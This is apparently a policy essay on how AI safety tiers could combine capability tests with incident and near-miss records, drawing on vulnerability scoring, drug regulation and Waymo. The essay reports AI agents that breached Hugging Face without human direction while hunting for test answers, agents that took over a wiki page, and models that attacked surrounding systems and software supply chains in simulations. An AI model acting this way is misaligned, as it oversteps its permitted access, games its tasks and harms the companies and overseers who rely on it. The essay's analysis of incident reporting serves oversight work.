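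The models' ability was much more serious than the damage they did. They found previously unknown security flaws at two technology companies and used them without a person directing the attack. The damage was limited partly because the models were looking for the answers to a test, not trying to destroy data or extort money, and partly because Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped them. A criminal group with a similar model would have different aims, and many hospitals and local governments have weaker defences.

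A damage scale would also have ranked the models in the wrong order for anyone trying to anticipate the next attack. It would have placed Sol, which took part in the breach, above Astra, which had no recorded damage but was far more capable in the December tests. The research model mainly responsible for the breach would have had the worst record of the three, although OpenAI had already deactivated it. Even Sol's record would be a poor guide to the public product, because OpenAI concluded from later tests that the product's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the breach.

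The episode is much more informative as a near miss than as a measure of damage. Suppose that before July an assessor gave a 50% chance that AI models could compromise a well-run technology company without human help. That probability should now be close to 100%, whether the clean-up cost $50,000 or $50 million. A damage score records the clean-up cost but omits most of what the event revealed about the models.

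To treat the breach as a near miss, an assessor must judge how much worse it could have been. An assessor who imagined the worst possible target could grade almost any intrusion as catastrophic. Assessors should therefore publish the assumptions behind any grade for potential harm so that others can dispute them.

Companies can also easily keep near misses private. In September, evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had not disclosed the takeover, according to Fortune. Reporting laws may not require companies to disclose such incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* noted that European rules might not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach.

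### Did companies need a real incident?

The argument for the opposite reading is that real incidents led companies to act when test results had not. Before July, OpenAI had rated Sol High and outside testers had reported its hacking ability, but the company still ran a similar model without monitoring. It paused much of that work immediately after the breach. Anthropic had kept records of its own incidents but discovered the incidents only when a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look.

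The incidents also drew in officials who had no role under the companies' policies. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had demanded more details from OpenAI and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena. American lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after Meta disclosed its own incident, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), posted by Lieu's office. Benchmark scores rarely lead to that kind of pressure because nobody has been harmed.

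Astra is evidence on the other side, because OpenAI announced restrictions the day after concluding that the model might be Critical, although it had not harmed anyone. But the company had disclosed its part in the breach only 17 days earlier, and nobody can know whether it would have been as cautious without that summer's incidents. An earlier case is slight evidence that it would have been. In June 2025, OpenAI began strengthening safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology, without a comparable incident to prompt it.

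Test results had therefore influenced how OpenAI prepared models for release, but they had done much less to make it protect its own research environment. The breach probably had more effect there. OpenAI also learned from the breach which protections were missing, which it could not have learned from a high score on a hacking test.

A company that learns from an incident may prepare too narrowly for a repeat of it. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the July evaluation to test whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned work. Sol did so in 56% of the simulations without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But on 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (software that other programs depend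 on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

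## Could one rule use both capability and damage?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to act on a capability warning and a real incident at the same time, without a rule for combining them. It told reporters that the Hugging Face breach had underscored "the urgency to bring safety and security up to model capabilities", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). People who manage software flaws, medicines and driverless cars have used both kinds of evidence for longer.

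### Software flaws: severity, recorded attacks and forecasts

Security teams can't fix every software flaw at once, so they have to choose which to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Like a capability rating, it describes what an attacker could do, not whether anyone has done it. The closest equivalent to a damage record is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers have used. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It uses data on past attacks and signs such as published attack code, so it resembles a risk estimate.

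Teams that choose fixes by severity alone try to fix too many flaws. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* estimates that a team fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have to fix 50.7% of all scored flaws. This would cover 74.6% of the flaws that attackers used in the next 30 days, but only about 6% of the team's fixes would be for those flaws. With EPSS, the team could get similar coverage by fixing 6% of all flaws, and 47% of its fixes would be for flaws that attackers used.

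An independent comparison was less favourable to EPSS, which Empirical Security develops. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) used each system to select 5% of flaws 30 days after publication, then counted how many of those CISA added to the catalogue over the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later added to the catalogue | Picked by EPSS | Picked by CVSS | Picked by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
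| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The 2025 result clearly favours EPSS. The 2026 result favours neither, because it depends on how the researchers broke ties. So many flaws shared a CVSS score of 9.8 that the tie-breaking rule determined 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the 2025 list. AI tiers have the same weakness. If most leading models reach the top tier, a regulator can't use the tier to decide which of them to inspect first.

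A forecast can give earlier warning than a record. A week after one flaw was published on 19 December 2025, EPSS gave it a 3.5% chance of being exploited. By 30 days after publication, that estimate had risen to 63.8%. CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 11 March, more than seven weeks after the higher estimate.

But forecasts also miss a lot. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, looked at monthly EPSS scores up to December 2024. Fewer than 20% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue had scored above 50% before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score before then. EPSS has improved since. The version released in June 2026 scored 0.633 on its makers' own measure, up from 0.514 for the previous version, where a random guess would get about 0.025 and a perfect model 1 (Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*).

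EPSS can improve because its makers see attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month. Frequent AI harms such as fraud might one day support a similar forecast, but catastrophic ones won't.

### Why a missing entry proves little

By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. It had added 1,363 entries to its list of exploited flaws in 2026, equal to about 1.4% of the number published.

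The 1.4% figure does not measure the chance that attackers will use a newly published flaw, because some flaws are first attacked long after publication. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws that joined its exploited list in the first half of the year, and 148 of them had been public for more than a year. Some of this year's flaws will likewise first be attacked in 2027 or later. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number published without any change in attacks. The percentage can also fall while defenders have less time to respond. The median gap between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

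The lists also differ. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double*), far fewer than VulnCheck had found in six months. VulnCheck runs decoys, real vulnerable computers that it leaves for attackers to find. Attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against these decoys, but CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

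One recent gap in CISA's catalogue concerns OpenEMR, a health-records program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes more than 1,000 attacks on VulnCheck's decoys in 23 days. The attacks used eight flaws, none of which was in the catalogue as of 4 December.

An entry in the catalogue is therefore strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the flaw is safe. Records of AI harm are much less complete than the catalogue, so a rule for AI should give more weight to recorded incidents than to their absence.

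### One deadline from four questions

CISA (2026) combined severity, exposure and recorded attacks in a directive for US federal agencies on 10 June. The directive merged two older ones, one on systems on the internet and one on flaws attackers were known to use. Agencies now answer four yes-or-no questions about each flaw. The table rearranges the deadlines in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* to show how a recorded attack changes them.

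| Can outsiders reach the system? | Can attackers automate the attack? | Control gained | Deadline with no recorded attack | Deadline after a recorded attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus investigation |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
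| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus investigation |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus investigation |

A recorded attack makes the requirement stricter in every row. But in the last row the agency has only three days even if no attack is known, because the flaw is so dangerous and exposed that waiting for one would be reckless. No row gives an agency extra time if months pass without an attack.

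An agency can get more time to fix a flaw by reducing the danger. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the example of taking a system off the internet. For the flaw in the last row, this would extend the deadline from 3 days to 60 if no attack had been recorded. After a recorded attack, it would not change the deadline, presumably because an intruder might already be inside.

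### A drug that passed its trials

Drug regulators use trials to decide whether a medicine may go on sale, but these can be too small or too short to reveal every harm. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999 after trials in several thousand patients. A year later, the VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. About 0.4% of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group.

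Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether this was true. The regulator added the findings to the drug's label in April 2002, and sales continued.

Better evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems affected 46 of the 1,287 people who took Vioxx and 26 of the 1,299 who took a placebo. The difference became apparent only after about 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

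This would have been hard to detect from individual doctors' reports, because many older people have heart attacks anyway. The comparison group made the extra cases visible. Some AI harms pose the same problem. A regulator that relied only on incident reports could miss a chatbot that made suicidal thinking a little more common, so it would also need studies with a comparison group.

Restrictions on a drug can also be loosened. In 2010 the same regulator restricted the diabetes drug Avandia over a suspected heart risk. In 2013 it lifted most of the restrictions because of better evidence, not just the lack of new problems since 2010. Experts had re-examined a large trial and found no higher risk of heart attack than with standard treatment.

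### Waymo's good record and its freeway ban

California admits driverless cars to its roads in stages, starting with a human safety driver on board and ending with a commercial service. Waymo has passed all of these stages. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a company analysis reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

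On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, although Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

The ban can be reconciled with the crash record. Waymo opened its freeway service to the public only in late 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on slower roads. Even the full record contains little evidence about deaths, because at the American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause only about three over the same distance. A car that ignores a road closure at freeway speed could kill several people at once, and an average crash rate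 wouldn't reveal that fault in advance.

But if Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers on freeways as its analysis found them to be overall, the ban may also put some passengers at greater risk, because they will now travel with human drivers. California limited that risk by applying the ban only to the type of road where the fault had appeared.

In medicine and transport, regulators use tests to decide whether a product may enter service, then change the conditions as evidence from its use comes in. The severity of a software flaw plays a similar part to those tests by setting the first deadline for fixing it. Some regulators tighten the conditions quickly. After a recorded attack, CISA gives agencies 14 days at most, and California barred Waymo's cars from freeways without waiting for a reported injury. The response to Vioxx was much slower, and the drug stayed on sale for about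 four years after the VIGOR trial. Regulators can also loosen conditions, as they did for Avandia after a better study. CISA can likewise relax a deadline when an agency removes the danger.

### A candidate rule for AI

A similar rule for AI could have three parts, applied separately to each type of harm:

1. Capability tests set a minimum tier before staff use a model widely and before the public gets access. No record of safe use can take the model below this minimum.
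2. An incident or near miss raises the tier provisionally if the early facts suggest that the same fault could do serious harm again. The stricter safeguards start at once and last until an investigation is complete.
3. A clean record can reverse an increase only if the harm is frequent, somebody independent counts it, and the amount of use is known. For rare harms, it takes a repair that outsiders have tested, or a finding that the system was not at fault.

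Under this rule, Grok's capability would have put its image editor in a low tier when X launched it. The first wave of abusive images would have raised Grok's tier for sexual abuse but not for biological weapons, and X would have had to restrict the editor until outside testers had checked a fix. Astra would still have become Critical for cybersecurity on its test results alone.

The rule might have made the biggest difference before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. If the company had treated this as a near miss, the rule would have required it to monitor its tests or stop them while it investigated.

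The closest published proposal is the one by Koessler and colleagues described earlier, which uses risk estimates to help set capability thresholds. Part 1 of the candidate rule fits this approach, but the proposal doesn't cover what should happen to a model's tier immediately after an incident. Their warning against strict rules based on unreliable estimates also applies to an automatic increase in tier. Such an increase is easier to defend if it is temporary and an investigator can reverse it.

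Less research covers the investigation and review that follow. To keep their survey of open problems in AI risk management manageable, Ziosi and colleagues left out monitoring, review and reporting.

The EU's code of practice already has part of such a rule. A company that signs the code must update its report on a model if it has reason to think its case for accepting the model's risk no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar one. But the company does the reassessment itself, and an incident doesn't automatically bring stricter safeguards in the meantime. The EU could require the next tier's safeguards until the company has finished its update and an outsider has checked it.

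### How much should one incident change?

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model belongs in a higher tier than its tests suggest. The chance of at least one incident in any quarter is 20% if the model belongs there and 4% if it doesn't.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models like this one, 100 belong in the higher tier, and 20 of those have an incident during the quarter. Of the other 900, 36 have an incident. So 56 models have incidents, and 20 of them, or about 36%, belong in the higher tier. Of the 944 models without an incident, 80, or about 8.5%, belong there.

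| Evidence | Chance that the model belongs in the higher tier |
|---|---|
| Before the quarter | 10% |
| After an incident | 36% |
| After a quiet quarter | 8.5% |

One incident moves the estimate by 26 percentage points, while one quiet quarter moves it by only 1.5. Even a model that belongs in the higher tier usually gets through a quarter without an incident, so a quiet quarter does little to distinguish it from a safer one. The difference therefore doesn't come from any bias towards caution by the assessor.

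Whether 36% justifies stricter safeguards depends on how much they cost and save. Suppose they cost $20 million a quarter and would save an expected $100 million a quarter if the model belongs in the higher tier. They are worthwhile if the chance that it belongs there is above 20%. The company should not add them at the start but should add them after an incident. It would take five quiet quarters in a row for the estimate to fall back below 20%.

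Few models stay in service unchanged for that long, and a good test could settle the matter sooner. Suppose the company repairs the fault and outside testers try to reproduce it. Suppose also that they would fail 90% of the time if the model no longer needs the higher tier, but 15% of the time if it still does. One failed attempt would then lower the estimate from 36% to 8.5%, about as much as ten quiet quarters would. The rule therefore requires a tested repair when the harm is rare.

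Periods without reported harm are much stronger evidence when the type of harm is frequent. Suppose the harm is overcharging by a shopping assistant, and the chance of at least one verified complaint in a quarter is 95% if the assistant belongs in the higher tier and 20% if it doesn't. A quarter without complaints would lower the estimated probability that it belongs in the higher tier from 10% to 0.7%. A regulator could reasonably relax the rules on that evidence if customers can easily complain and somebody independent counts the complaints.

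The rule relies on probabilities that nobody knows. If a model that doesn't need the higher tier had a 10% chance of an incident, instead of 4%, one incident would raise the estimated chance that a model needs that tier to only 18%, and the stricter safeguards would not be worth their cost. Assessors should therefore publish their assumptions before an incident occurs, when they have less reason to choose numbers that suit the answer they want.

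### Would tiers only ever rise?

The candidate rule makes tiers easier to raise than to lower. Over several years, almost every widely used model will have some incident, so companies could end up with expensive restrictions on all of them. Users would lose useful services, and a top tier that included all these models would be as uninformative as a score of 9.8 shared by thousands of flaws.

If the investigator hasn't reported within, say, 60 days, the regulator should have to give a public reason for extending the increase. A company that makes a repair should also return to its former tier, while the incident remains on record. Similarly, a software flaw stays in CISA's catalogue after an agency patches it, but the agency has met its duty to fix it.

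This doesn't fully answer the objection for catastrophic harms. If capability tests can't rule out that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, its minimum tier won't fall, however many years pass without harm. Only better laboratory trials, or better defences against an attack, could justify lowering it. A company may have to pay for unnecessary safeguards for years, which is a good reason for governments to help fund the trials.

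### What if nobody agrees about the cause?

A company has a reason to dispute an incident that would raise its model's tier, and its competitors have a reason to exaggerate one. If the safeguards applied only after everyone agreed about the incident, the company could delay them indefinitely, but if every allegation were accepted, anyone could restrict a product by filing a complaint.

An assessor can use partial evidence. In the invented example, suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that the model was involved in the only reported incident. The estimate should be about 22%, halfway between 36% and 8.5%. This is slightly above the 20% at which the safeguards are worth their cost, so the provisional increase should stay. If investigators later put the chance of involvement at 25%, the estimate would fall to about 15% and the increase should end.

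The regulator would also need to set the minimum evidence required to start the process, such as logs or a victim's records. A strict standard excludes false claims but also many true ones, as the gaps in CISA's catalogue suggest. That is acceptable for a rule about raising tiers, as long as nobody treats a lack of recorded cases as evidence of safety.

### Does the rule punish popular products?

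A product with more users will have more incidents even if it is no more dangerous per use. If every incident counted equally, the rule would put popular products in higher tiers and leave carelessly made products with few users in lower ones.

The calculation can correct for how much a model is used. Suppose the model in the invented example were used ten times as much, with the same independent risk per unit of use. The chance of at least one incident in a quarter would rise from 20% to 89% if the model belonged in the higher tier, and from 4% to 34% if it didn't.

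| Chance that the model belongs in the higher tier | Original use | Ten times the use |
|---|---|---|
| Before the quarter | 10% | 10% |
| After at least one incident | 36% | 23% |
| After a quiet quarter | 8.5% | 1.8% |

An incident is weaker evidence against a widely used model than against a rarely used one, and a quarter without incidents is stronger evidence in its favour. A company that wants its rating adjusted for usage has to disclose how much people use its product, which gives it a reason to publish figures it might otherwise keep private.

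A company should consider how many people use its system when it chooses safeguards. If the same fault affects ten times as many people, fixing it is worth roughly ten times as much. A company with many users may therefore need to act on a weaker suspicion of a fault than a company with few.

### Models that nobody can recall

Raising a model's tier does little once people have downloaded its weights, because the developer can't add safeguards to their copies. The problem is milder for other software, where developers can release a fix but some users never install it. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its exploited list in the first half of 2026, 55 had been public for more than four years.

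For open-weight models, nearly all the protection therefore has to come from part 1 of the rule. Testers should judge the model without safeguards and after the kinds of retraining that a capable attacker could afford, and make some allowance for better tools in future. A developer that can't rule out catastrophic misuse under those conditions shouldn't publish the weights and count on correcting the mistake after incidents occur.

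Knowing about an incident would still have some value after the model is published. Hosting companies could stop offering the model, and defenders could prepare for similar attacks. The developer and its competitors would also have evidence for raising the next model's tier before its release. None of this would protect people from the copies already in use.

### What an independent investigator would need

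Evidence can disappear within hours. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the guidance accompanying CISA's directive gives agencies a timetable that starts when CISA lists a flaw. If the flaw calls for an investigation, agencies should work out within 2 hours what it could affect. Over the rest of the first day, before applying a patch, they should save data that would be lost if the computer were switched off. They should analyse the evidence on the second day and finish a report by the end of the third.

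Someone investigating an AI incident would need the same power to preserve evidence, starting when the company first learns of a possible incident. If a company normally deletes conversations after 30 days, an investigator who arrives in the sixth week may find the relevant ones gone. The company should also keep a sealed copy of the exact system involved, including the model's weights, instructions, filters and available tools. These details can greatly change the result, as OpenAI found when it repeated its July tests with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

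With that copy, the investigator could run the system again and see how often the fault recurs. Logs of tool use would show what the model did, and counts of similar sessions would show how often it had the chance to do the same thing. Internal alerts and messages would show whether staff had seen earlier signs, but staff would need protection from retaliation to explain them. In the Hugging Face case, some of the evidence belonged to Hugging Face, Modal and other companies, so the investigator would also need legal power to obtain records from outside companies.

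An investigation's independence depends on who can end it. Anthropic arranged for METR to examine its three incidents, which is better than examining them alone, but a company that invites an investigator can also limit the investigation. A public body could appoint investigators and pay them from a levy on all large developers. It could also decide what to redact, since some logs will contain private conversations or instructions for an attack.

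Companies may resist giving investigators full access if every finding could be used against them in court. American aviation partly solves this problem by barring lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they can still use the underlying facts. An investigator's report on an AI model could have similar protection in court and still determine the model's tier. The company would remain liable for the harm but would have less reason to fight the investigation.
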